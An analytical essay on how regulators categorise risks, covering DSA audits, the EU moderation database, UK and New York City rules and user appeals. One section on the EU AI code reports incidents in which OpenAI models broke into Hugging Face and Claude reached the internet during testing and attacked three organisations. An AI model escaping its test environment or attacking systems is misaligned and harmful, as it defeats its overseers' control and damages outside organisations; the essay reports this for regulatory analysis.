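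The legal scholar Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, criticises the groups as vague and mismatched. "Civic discourse", for example, is not an established legal term, and the DSA doesn't define it. Griffin also struggles to think of a widely discussed platform problem that couldn't count as a fundamental rights issue. An operator can therefore hardly claim that a harm lies outside Article 34, but it has a lot of freedom to decide what each risk means.

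Article 34(2) also lists causes that operators must consider, including content moderation, advertising and the recommender systems that select what each user sees. Article 35(1) requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the specific risks and gives examples such as age checks and labels on manipulated images.

### Audit conclusions cover obligations

Under Article 37, these operators must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal obligation. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

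An obligation is a task, such as assessing or reducing risks, that covers every harm. The auditor must analyse how the platform judged the probability and severity of each risk and how it chose measures against it, but reaches only one conclusion per obligation. A platform that handles terrorism well and self-harm badly therefore gets a single result for Article 35(1). Whether the self-harm failure makes that result negative depends largely on the auditor's "materiality threshold", the point at which failures become serious enough to affect the conclusion. The auditor may express this threshold in words instead of numbers.

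Each conclusion also needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. The Commission doesn't set a numerical confidence level, such as the 95 percent statisticians often use. It requires the auditor to justify the sample size and, where relevant, ensure that samples represent groups such as minors.

The platform strongly influences the standard it is audited against, because the auditor bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmark of reviewing reports of suicidal posts within three days, an auditor who thinks three days is far too long can call the result "positive with comments" and criticise the benchmark in the comments. The auditor has more discretion under Article 35, because the Commission also asks whether the platform's measures are effective. Even so, outsiders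 need to see the benchmark to understand the result. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the platforms' own benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first round of reports.

Most auditors avoided judging how well platforms dealt with particular harms. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

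### Whether an auditor can fail a platform on one harm

X, formerly Twitter, was the only platform in that first round to receive negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI Consulting's audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), divides Articles 34 and 35 into four obligations.

| Obligation | Result | FTI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 34(1): assess systemic risks | Compliant apart from timing | X finished its first assessment late |
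| 34(2): consider their causes | Negative | X had not fully assessed each recommender system, or its policy of limiting the reach of some posts instead of removing them |
| 34(3): keep supporting documents | No conclusion, according to Albert | FTI could not verify that X had kept them |
| 35(1): reduce the risks | Negative | X did not measure whether its controls worked, had not applied measures to its algorithms and had weak age checks |

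FTI's criticism of age checks, which concerns minors, contributed to its negative conclusion under Article 35(1). But FTI reached no separate conclusions under that article on minors, suicide, terrorism or elections, so a reader cannot tell from the overall conclusion whether X dealt adequately with any of them. The failure under Article 34(2) is even less specific to one harm, because a recommender system can spread every kind of harmful post.

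An auditor can fail a platform more directly when the law sets a separate obligation for a harm or a group of users. Article 28 of the DSA covers the protection of minors, and FTI assessed X's compliance with it separately. FTI found that X relied on users to state their own age and lacked sufficient controls for minors' privacy, safety and security. The DSA has no equivalent article for self-harm among adults.

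Auditors could probably reach separate conclusions on each of the four groups of risk under the existing rules. The platform and the auditor have to agree in writing on a full list of the obligations to audit, and nothing in the regulation obviously stops them from listing each group separately. The auditor would then reach one conclusion on assessing and one on reducing each group, for a total of eight instead of two. Each conclusion would need enough evidence of its own, which would make the audit more expensive.

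Finer units would also leave less unassessed when an auditor declines to reach a conclusion. Most of the large audit firms belong to an industry group that advises them not to judge an obligation while the Commission is investigating it. Albert found that AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for this reason. Much of the Commission's early investigation of TikTok concerned addictive design and minors, but the missing opinion also affected elections and illegal content. An auditor who assessed each harm separately could have withheld judgement only on the harms under investigation.

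X ended up in the same position. It refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO declined to reach conclusions on ten provisions under investigation, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). It still gave X a "negative" overall opinion, which it said would otherwise have been "positive with comments". X's overall result had also been negative the year before, but because the auditor had found failures.

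Totals across platforms have the same weakness. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports that the share of negative results fell from 11 to 6 percent between the first and second rounds. KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the DSA, calls this a steady improvement but notes that Commission investigations limit the overall conclusions. At least two negative results disappeared because X's new auditor left those questions open.

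### Named risks in the EU code for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The code names four systemic risks:

- CBRN, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
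- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, such as large-scale hacking
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to influence people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

A developer that signs the code must assess all four risks. It must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and decide whether each risk it identifies is acceptable. The unit of assessment is therefore the individual risk, whereas the DSA uses the obligation, and a good result on cyber offence cannot offset a bad one on manipulation.

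The code is stricter about the four named risks. For each, the developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For a risk that the developer found itself, it can use other criteria if tiers would not suit. Encouragement of suicide is not one of the four, so the developer would first have to decide whether it counts as a systemic risk. It might reasonably decide that it does for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

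Companies may also use outside tests that cover only part of the list. Waibl and colleagues mapped the harm categories of BELLS-O, their benchmark of moderation systems, to the code so that companies could use the results to show coverage of the threats the code names. They left out one of the four risks, loss of control, because they considered it not applicable to filters. That makes sense for a test of filters, but excellent BELLS-O scores would give a developer no evidence about whether its AI agents stay under control.

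The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can investigate suspected failures and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026 that may be the Office's first big test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

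The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The incidents appear to fit two of the named risks, since the agents escaped their test environments (loss of control) and attacked other organisations' computers (cyber offence). The legal dispute is about whether the AI Act applied, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. If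 those lawyers are right, the companies had no duty under the Act when the harm occurred, even though the code names both risks.

### Separate assessments in the UK

Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires an operator whose users share content with each other to assess the risk from each kind of "priority illegal content" separately. In its December 2024 guidance, Ofcom, the communications regulator, grouped more than 130 priority offences into 17 kinds, including terrorism, fraud, hate, intimate image abuse, and encouraging or assisting suicide. For each kind, the operator must assign a risk level of negligible, low, medium or high and keep a written record of its reasons.

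The Online Safety Act divides risks into finer categories than the DSA does, which gives Ofcom a clear starting point. If a forum popular with depressed teenagers rates its suicide risk as low, Ofcom can ask for the evidence behind that rating, whatever the forum concluded about fraud. But operators do the assessments themselves and the Act, unlike the DSA, does not require a yearly outside audit, so the British system depends more on the regulator to check them.

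All remaining offences share the category "other illegal content". Until January 2026, this included encouraging someone to seriously injure themselves. The government then made that a priority offence, along with cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image). Ofcom's count of 17 predates the change. A platform that had covered self-harm in a general assessment of "other" offences now has to assess it as priority content, even if nothing on the platform has changed.

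### Combined groups in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies categories of people rather than categories of harm. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must first have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects different groups. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio of 1 means the tool selects both groups equally often. The city requires these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

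The combinations can reveal a gap that the broader groups hide completely. Suppose 400 people apply, with 100 in each of four combined groups.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

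The tool selects half of the women and half of the men, and half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so its impact ratios by sex and by race are both 1. But it selects 40 percent of Black men and white women, compared with 60 percent of Black women and white men, which gives a ratio of 0.67. Federal guidelines from 1978 used 0.8 as a rough warning level for discrimination, so the tool would pass on sex and on race but fall below that level when the two are combined. Similarly, a chatbot could fail equally often with adults and teenagers, and equally often on self-harm and other topics, but unusually often with teenagers asking about self-harm.

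The city lets the auditor exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the published summary must still include that group's number of applicants and selection rate. Excluding small groups is sensible, but a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. With 10,000 applicants, the auditor may exclude a group of 199, which is large enough to estimate a selection rate to within about 7 percentage points. With 400 applicants, the auditor must include a group of 10, whose selection rate depends heavily on chance.

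### Whether naming a category creates a duty

The British change on self-harm supports the argument that naming a category creates a duty, since operators gained a specific task because the government added an offence to a list. The audit of X also supports it, since much of what FTI criticised corresponds to something the DSA names, including recommender systems, deliberate manipulation of the service, age checks and labels on manipulated images. The last two appear in Article 35(1) only as examples of measures a platform may take, but FTI recommended both. When an item is named, an auditor has a basis for criticism that the platform can't easily dismiss as personal opinion.

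The same audit supports the objection that operators and auditors will keep to the list. In the reasons given in its summary, FTI never faults X for overlooking a harm that the DSA doesn't name. The problem is clearer in New York City, where the list, unlike the DSA's, is closed. An employer there can comply with the audit requirement without checking whether its software rejects older or disabled applicants.

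The European and British lists are open, at least on paper, so the objection applies mainly to how operators and auditors use them. An auditor can easily check whether a platform assessed the risk to elections, but it is much harder to show that the platform should have thought of a new risk. BDO warned in its report on X that identifying systemic risks relies on known risks and expert judgement, and may therefore miss unprecedented events.

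The DSA does have a way to make platforms aware of more risks. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks and the best practices for reducing them. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical study of the Board's first report, found that the Board said it was not assessing whether platforms comply, identified no best practices, and added little beyond a summary of public information.

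Naming a category of risk in law doesn't achieve much if nobody defines good performance. Platforms have had to assess risks to civic discourse and elections since the DSA's first round. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by two civil society groups, compared how Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X covered these risks, and found no substantive progress in the second-round reports of November 2025. The shared category let the reviewers compare the five companies, but it apparently did not make the companies do much better. CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, from a Brussels think tank, proposes benchmarks for what platforms should achieve in each risk area, which would give auditors a standard that the platforms had not written themselves.

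Evidence on AI developers is thinner. Google's reports are detailed on the EU code's four risks and coarse on everyday harms, as both sides would predict. This doesn't prove that the code caused the difference, because Google was already studying weapons and cyber risks before the code existed. But Google added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks in September 2025, two months after the code appeared, so the code's list may have had some influence.

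The objection supports checking the open part of a list more than it supports removing the named categories. A regulator could require each operator to record which unlisted harms it considered, what evidence it examined and why it dismissed any of them. An auditor could then compare that record with user complaints and news reports from the same year. If a platform had received 500 complaints about a new kind of blackmail and its record didn't mention blackmail, the auditor would have specific grounds for a negative conclusion.

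## Catch-all categories in the EU record of moderation decisions

A named category helps an auditor only if moderators use it. Even a long taxonomy produces vague records if they file most cases under "other". An outsider therefore has to check both how much detail the taxonomy offers and how much the operator supplies.

The effective number of categories is one measure of how much detail a platform supplies. If *p*ᵢ is the share of records in category *i*, the effective number is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², which ecologists use to measure species diversity. A platform that spreads its records evenly over 16 categories has an effective number of 16. If it puts 80 percent of them in one category and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15, the number falls to about 1.6. A low number doesn't prove careless filing, since a marketplace may remove little except counterfeit goods, but an outsider can't learn much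 from categories that a platform hardly uses.

The EU's moderation database is a very large public test of this. Platforms have to send it a statement of reasons for every moderation decision. In September 2026 the European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months.

### What one record contains

Suppose someone posts that a suicidal 15-year-old would be brave to kill herself, and a social network removes the post. The record leaves out the post for privacy reasons, so outsiders depend on the fields that the platform fills in. The table shows some of the fields in the European Commission's schema, filled in carefully for this post.

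| Field | Required | Careful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ground | Yes | The platform's own terms (the alternative is "illegal content") |
| Facts and circumstances | Yes | Free text of up to 5,000 characters |
| Content type | Yes | Text |
| Category | Yes, one of 16 | Self-harm |
| Additional category | No | Protection of minors |
| Keywords | No | Suicide |
| Whether the content was also illegal | No | Yes, if encouraging suicide is a crime there |

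A careless platform could leave the optional fields blank, write "This post broke our rules" and choose the category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The database would accept that record. It rejects records with invalid entries or missing required ones, but it can't check the category against the post because it never receives the post.

The decision ground is the platform's authority for acting, either the law or its own terms, while the category is the kind of problem it found. A platform can therefore remove the suicide post under its own terms and still file it as self-harm.

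### What the 99.8 percent figure measures

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million records that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms gave their own terms as the ground for the decision in 99.8 percent of the records and relied on the law in 0.2 percent.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, misread this figure as evidence that platforms file almost everything under a catch-all category. Kaushal and colleagues were measuring the decision ground. Their 99.8 percent includes, for example, the TikTok records that gave "Harassment and Bullying" as the rule broken, which made up about a third of TikTok's terms-based records. A platform could file every decision under a precise category and still contribute to the 99.8 percent.

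The figure isn't a good measure of how much content was legal, either. Amazon recorded breaches of German packaging and electronics laws as violations of its own terms. A platform can write most legal duties into its terms and then enforce the terms, so it doesn't have to interpret the laws of 27 countries.

Kaushal and colleagues found vague entries in other fields of the records. Google Shopping pasted the same general paragraph into the facts field in 99.5 percent of its records, and TikTok used the same short sentence in 98.5 percent. Whenever Facebook based a decision on its terms, it cited section 3.2. Across all platforms, the optional field for a link to the relevant rule was empty in 99.9 percent of records. AliExpress was more specific, and told one seller that a product looked too much like another brand's logo.

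### The July 2025 alignment

Platforms must also publish transparency reports, which give totals for a period rather than individual decisions. Before July 2025, each company could choose its own format for these totals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, and on 1 July 2025 the European Commission changed the database's categories to match it.

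The template has 17 categories, of which 14 name a type of harm or violation and three are catch-alls. One catch-all is for other violations of the platform's terms. The other two are for cases where a public authority or a user asked for action without specifying what was illegal. The database omits the catch-all for public authorities, so it has 16 categories.

The old database had 14 categories. The Commission added cyber violence, cyber violence against women, consumer information infringements and unspecified user notices. It removed "Non-consensual behaviour" and "Pornography or sexualized content", and replaced the vague "Scope of platform service" with "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

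Removing the pornography category made the catch-all larger. The template now lists adult sexual material and nudity as subcategories of "other violation", so a platform that removes an ordinary pornographic photo is supposed to file it there. In the November 2023 sample, "adult content" accounted for 87.4 percent of Pinterest's terms-based decisions. If Pinterest's mix of removals has stayed similar, most of its records now belong in the catch-all.

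The instructions for the template are otherwise fairly strict about catch-alls. A specific category takes precedence over a general one, and a platform may use "other violation" only for content that fits none of the 14 named categories. For example, a platform that removes a post under its own rule against bullying must count the post under cyber violence. The counts for the subcategories must add up to the count for their parent. Each parent has an "other" subcategory, but a platform that uses it must describe what it contains. The platform could, for instance, add a row for doxing, the publication of someone's private details.

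The instructions give platforms a rule for choosing between a named category and the catch-all, at least for the reports, although Ranucci and colleagues argue that no such rule exists because every banned post also violates the platform's terms. The database can still be less detailed than the reports, because the subcategories that a platform must count in its report are only optional keywords in the database. For example, a platform could report 4,000 suicide posts in its half-yearly totals and leave the keyword blank in all 4,000 database records.

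### Platform rules that are not about harm

Most of the database's categories are harms, but platforms' terms also cover much else, such as who may open an account and how sellers must present their goods. Ranucci and colleagues tested how well the categories fit those terms. They collected 447 English-language policy documents from 31 very large platforms and search engines, and split them into passages of up to 8,000 characters. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, the categories, their official subcategories and 20 worked examples. They asked it to identify the categories each passage addressed and quote the words that supported each choice.

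The model used "other violation" for 1,330 of its 6,225 assignments (21.4 percent), and this was the only category it found on all 31 services. Intellectual property was the next most common, with 753 assignments, while self-harm had 101 and cyber violence against women had 19. The researchers used 17 categories, including one called "Not captured by any high-level category" that isn't in the Commission's current list. The model used that category only 31 times, so it hardly affects the results.

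The 21.4 percent is probably too high. One of the researchers, who had no legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. She agreed with 29.8 percent of the model's assignments to named categories and 12 percent of its assignments to "other violation". A crude correction using those two figures would lower the catch-all's share to about 10 percent, though 75 passages are too few for a reliable estimate. With a single annotator, it's also impossible to tell how many of the disagreements were due to model errors. Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the model's results as suggestive.

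The model also had an easier task than a platform does, because it could give a passage several categories, while a platform must choose one main category for each decision. "Other violation" often appeared alongside a named category, including 352 times with scams. The researchers took this as a sign of overlap, but a passage of 8,000 characters can easily contain a rule against scams and an unrelated rule about nudity, in which case both labels would be right.

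Their better evidence is the list of subcategories, which anyone can check. The list includes "Goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform" under "other violation" and "Prohibited or restricted products" under unsafe products. A bottle of vodka on a site that bans alcohol fits both. The catch-all also has "Age-specific restrictions", while the category for minors has "Age-specific restrictions concerning minors". It's hard to think of a case that belongs only in the first, other than one like a dating site's minimum age of fifty. The Commission's precedence rule settles both conflicts in favour of the named category, but a moderator has to know the rule. The researchers also count adult material and nudity as overlaps with the categories for minors and cyber violence. That seems weaker, because a nude photo that an adult willingly posted of herself fits neither.

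Some rules have no suitable category. For example, the list has none for sellers who fail an identity check or users who aren't eligible for an account. Wikipedia's documents matched only two of the 14 named categories. The November 2023 records suggest that such rules can account for a lot of enforcement. Google Shopping submitted 52 percent of the terms-based records in that sample, and 37 percent of its records concerned promotional text printed over a product photo. Together, these shares imply that about 19 percent of the terms-based decisions in the sample enforced a rule about the layout of product photos, which wouldn't fit sensibly in any list of harms.

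### Same categories, different counts

The alignment made it possible to compare a platform's records in the database with the totals in its own report. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) does this for eight large platforms, using all 630 million statements they submitted in the second half of 2025, the first period under the common template. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative under its own terms, as counted in the database and in the platform's report. The two counts should in principle be the same.

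| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's report (millions) | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 | 48.25 | 1.0 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |
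| X | None | 20.87 | No ratio |

The figures that Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business report nearly match those in the database, while those for LinkedIn, Snapchat and the rest of YouTube differ widely. X sends the database only records about illegal content, so none of the 20.87 million actions in its report appear there.

Late filing can't explain gaps of this size. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, which would move some decisions into the next half-year, but others would arrive from the half-year before. The DSA doesn't require a statement of reasons for bulk commercial spam, which might account for part of the gap on a site like YouTube. That exemption wouldn't explain why platforms sometimes filed more records than the actions they reported. Snapchat filed about 1.76 million records of action after users' notices of illegal content, but reported only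 2,961 such actions.

Trujillo and colleagues compared these totals but not the counts for each category. But if YouTube's report covers 29.95 million actions and its records cover 0.17 million, the category counts can't all match. Someone looking up how many self-harm videos YouTube removed could find two very different numbers under the same heading. The Commission had standardised the category names without making sure that platforms counted the same decisions.

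The researchers suspect that some companies have separate teams or systems for database records and reports. They scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X scored 1 for its database records but 4.67 for its report, which tied for the highest score, so an auditor who read only the report would have thought X was one of the best.

Platforms also filled in other fields in ways that can't be right. X labelled nearly all of its 218,000 records as synthetic media, meaning content that software generated or altered, and only a few dozen as text. The field offers eight content types, but X's effective number, by the formula above, was about one. X also recorded that it made nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their records as fully automated, although their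 reports describe extensive automation.

Platforms rarely filled in the optional field for content that was also illegal. Only Snapchat did so systematically, marking 28.9 percent of its terms-based actions as involving illegal content. LinkedIn and Pinterest explained that they file content under their terms if it breaks both the law and their own rules. The decision ground therefore doesn't show how often these platforms remove illegal content.

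### Are platforms or categories to blame?

Platforms have reasons to choose general labels, which take less work and give a regulator less to dispute. If a platform files 50,000 posts as self-harm, the Commission can ask why there are so many, but it would have no particular question to ask about 50,000 "other violations". Ranucci and colleagues suggest that a company worried about enforcement may find the broader category safer. Checkstep, a moderation software vendor, speculates about such a motive for TikTok's sudden switch of categories in October 2023 in *TikTok DSA Statement of Reasons*.

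The best evidence against the platforms is that they fill in the same form so differently. In 2023, AliExpress wrote specific explanations while Facebook repeated one sentence. Comparing YouTube's own records is even better evidence, because the company is the same. It submitted a nearly complete set of records for adverts and almost none for user content, a difference the design of the categories can't explain.

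Ranucci and colleagues argue that poor category design is also partly responsible. Their language model used the catch-all more than any named category, even though it had no legal risk to avoid and no effort to save. This is weak evidence, because their own annotator rejected 88 percent of the model's catch-all labels. The shop pictures and the subcategory list are more convincing. The categories require a platform to file a promotional overlay or a nude photo under "other violation".

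Both causes appear in the content type field. More than three quarters of the records from Facebook and Instagram have the type "other", and in all of those the platform specified that it had acted on an account. The Commission's list has no entry for accounts, so Meta could hardly have chosen a better type. Pinterest also chose "other" for all its records, and described 99.7 percent of them as a "Pin". A pin is usually an image or a video, and the list has entries for both. Someone who saw only the share of "other" would judge the two companies about equally vague.

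The design of the categories probably explains much of the legitimate use of the catch-all, while platforms' choices explain the blank fields, stock sentences and missing records. Ranucci and colleagues say they can't tell how much each factor contributes, because they compared documents rather than decisions. An auditor with access to the removed posts could find out by drawing 500 records at random from a platform's catch-all and having trained reviewers refile them under the Commission's instructions. The categories would need fixing if the reviewers left 450 records where they were, but if they moved 450 to named categories, the platform would have to explain why it hadn't used those categories itself.

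### Proposed changes

Ranucci and colleagues want the Commission to make more of the database's fields mandatory, and so do Trujillo and colleagues. Requiring keywords should create fairly little extra work for platforms. They already have to count their own-initiative decisions by subcategory for their reports, so they should have the information.

Platforms can still fill a mandatory field with nonsense. Content type was mandatory when X called almost everything synthetic media, and the facts field was mandatory when Google Shopping pasted in its paragraph. But a wrong keyword, unlike a blank, can be checked. If a platform files a bullying post under "Language requirements", an auditor who sees the post can show that the entry is false. The Commission could also require a description whenever a platform chooses the keyword "Not captured by any other keyword". It already requires one in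 the reports, but the description is optional in the database.

Ranucci and colleagues also propose a separate mandatory field for the kind of rule the platform enforced, such as a rule about harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility. This looks like their most useful idea, because it would let outsiders interpret the size of the catch-all. Suppose a marketplace files 1,000 records and puts 400 of them under "other violation", a share that looks very bad. The new field might show that 350 of those 400 involved rules about product photos and seller accounts, and that the other 650 records were all about harm. The catch-all would then hold only 50 of the 650 harm records, or about 8 percent. AI developers could use the same field in their own reports, since their terms also mix bans on dangerous uses with commercial rules, such as bans on reselling access.

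Another proposal is to add categories for particular types of service, so that an encyclopedia and a marketplace need not use identical lists. Ranucci and colleagues would keep the current list as a common core and attach the extra categories to the field for kinds of rule. This would preserve comparisons between services, which addresses the objection that the Commission has only just given everyone the same categories. The extra categories would still need definitions, training and checks for misfiling. They seem worth the effort for shops, which enforce many rules unrelated to harm, but less so for adult platforms, where the Commission would be maintaining a list for a handful of companies.

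Clearer subcategories would be the easiest improvement. The Commission could merge the two entries for banned goods and say which age restrictions don't concern minors. It could also give adult material a named category again, which would take a common and easily recognised type of content out of "other violation". Ranucci and colleagues don't propose these specific changes, but they do ask for subcategories that overlap less.

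None of this would fix the missing records. Trujillo and colleagues propose that software check every report against the template before the platform can publish it. This would catch subtotals that don't add up, and would have caught Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube giving accuracy figures by country when the template requires them by language. If the Commission also compared each report's totals with the database, it would notice a gap like YouTube's immediately and could ask for an explanation. The Commission would still need someone to read the posts to find a suicide case filed under "other violation".

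## Reasons given to users and their appeals

A user whose post is removed knows what it said, and so can check the operator's reason for removing it. Nobody can do this from the EU's database. Contestability, a person's ability to dispute a decision on its stated ground, depends on how specific that ground is.

Suppose a football fan writes that the supporters of a rival club are rats, and a platform removes the post. If the platform tells him only that he "broke our rules", he has to guess which rule. He might appeal by saying that he never swore, when the moderator had objected to the word "rats".

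If a platform acts against a user's post about a football rivalry and gives "hate speech" as the reason, he can look up the policy and argue that football rivalry isn't hatred. But the policy may also cover slurs, threats and claims that some groups are inferior, so he may still be answering the wrong objection.

If the reason given is "dehumanising comparison of a protected group", the user can admit the comparison but argue that supporters of a football club aren't a protected group, which leaves the reviewer one question to settle. If the club has a large Jewish following, the platform might reply that he was really insulting Jews. He could lose the appeal, but both sides would be arguing about the same question.

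Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews such disputes, describes an appeal that depended on this point in its *Transparency Report* (2026). TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The reviewers found that the post behind the suspension didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. They recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike against the account, and TikTok did.

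A precise reason can also show a user that an appeal is hopeless. In March 2026 a non-profit complained about racist Instagram posts around a Champions League match, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. Meta's policy specifically forbids such comparisons, but Meta had left the posts up. Appeals Centre Europe found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed. If Meta had removed the posts and cited that rule, the users who posted them would have had little to argue.

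### What EU law requires

Kaushal and colleagues write that Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons to cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to appeal. The platform must also explain why the content breaches that law or contract term. The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", according to the copy of the rules that Prighter, a compliance company, publishes as *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

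How specific a reason a platform can reasonably give depends partly on its taxonomy. If a moderator picked "dehumanising comparison" from a menu, the platform can hardly claim that "hate speech" was the most specific reason available. If a classifier returned only "hate speech", a person would have to look at the post again to give a more specific reason. A platform with millions of removals could argue that this isn't reasonable, so a coarse taxonomy can limit the detail in every notice it sends.

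Article 20 gives users a free internal complaint system, and the platform can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to any certified outside body. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also use both routes.

The outside body's decision isn't binding. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. The centre can question and judge a platform, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but it can't impose consequences itself.

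### A correct removal under the wrong label

Suppose the fan had called one named supporter a rat, which breaks the platform's harassment rule, but the platform had removed the post as hate speech. He could show that the stated reason was wrong, even though the platform was right to remove the post.

Under Article 20, a platform must reverse a removal if the complaint shows that the content is neither illegal nor against the platform's terms. This post is against the terms, which suggests that it should stay down. The text in Prighter also requires a reversal if the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". If hate speech carries a 30-day suspension and harassment carries only a warning, the platform should lift the suspension.

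The platform should also correct the label. The DSA doesn't explicitly cover this situation, but a statement of reasons that names the wrong rule hardly meets Article 17. The fan has so far answered only the wrong accusation, so he should get a new statement and another chance to appeal.

A similar problem arises when someone reports a post under the wrong rule. A media organisation complained to Appeals Centre Europe about a TikTok video that put a false voiceover on a newsreader's report about the war in Ukraine. The organisation cited TikTok's misinformation policy, but the reviewers found that the video broke the policy on AI-generated content and decided that TikTok should not have left it up. They evidently didn't hold the organisation to the policy it had cited, which seems right, since people who report posts can't be expected to know a platform's rules as well as the platform does.

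How reviewers treat wrong labels affects the error rates an operator reports. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts as hate speech and every author appeals. Careful reviewers find that 900 posts are hate speech, 60 are harassment and 40 broke no rule.

| Treatment of the 60 harassing posts | Posts restored | Reported error rate | Hate speech total after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them down, keep the label | 40 | 4% | 960 |
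| Keep them down, correct the label | 40 | 4% wrong removals, 6% wrong labels | 900 |
| Restore them | 100 | 10% | 900 |

Keeping the wrong label leaves the hate speech total 60 too high. Restoring the posts fixes the total but puts 60 harassing posts back online because they were mislabelled. Restoring them would also penalise platforms for having specific categories. A platform whose only label is "broke our rules" can never choose the wrong one, so it would report a 4 percent error rate for the same 1,000 removals. Correcting the label and publishing the two rates separately avoids both problems.

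Appeals Centre Europe reports only whether it upheld or overturned each decision, so its figures don't show how many correct removals had the wrong label.

Reviewers also have to notice the mistake. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied how a wrong label influences people. The researchers asked 450 participants in Germany to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German criminal law. Some participants saw one provision that an AI system suggested, with a short explanation, while others saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each participant saw two illegal posts, and for one of them the researchers made the AI favour the wrong provision.

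When the AI was wrong, 46 percent of participants given a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74 percent of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well, at 87 and 82 percent. Wrong suggestions misled participants most when they were close to the right answer, such as incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred.

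The participants weren't trained reviewers, so the effect on professionals may be smaller, but finer categories create more of these near misses. An operator could guard against them by having the appeal reviewer classify the post before seeing the original label.

### Whether a reason leads to a rule

TikTok's explanations are easy to read but hard to use. In *Linking Transparency and Accountability*, Esser and Spanakis (2025) collected about 1.2 billion of TikTok's statements from the EU database. Ten stock explanations covered more than 85 percent of them, and one about harassment and trolling covered more than 36 percent.

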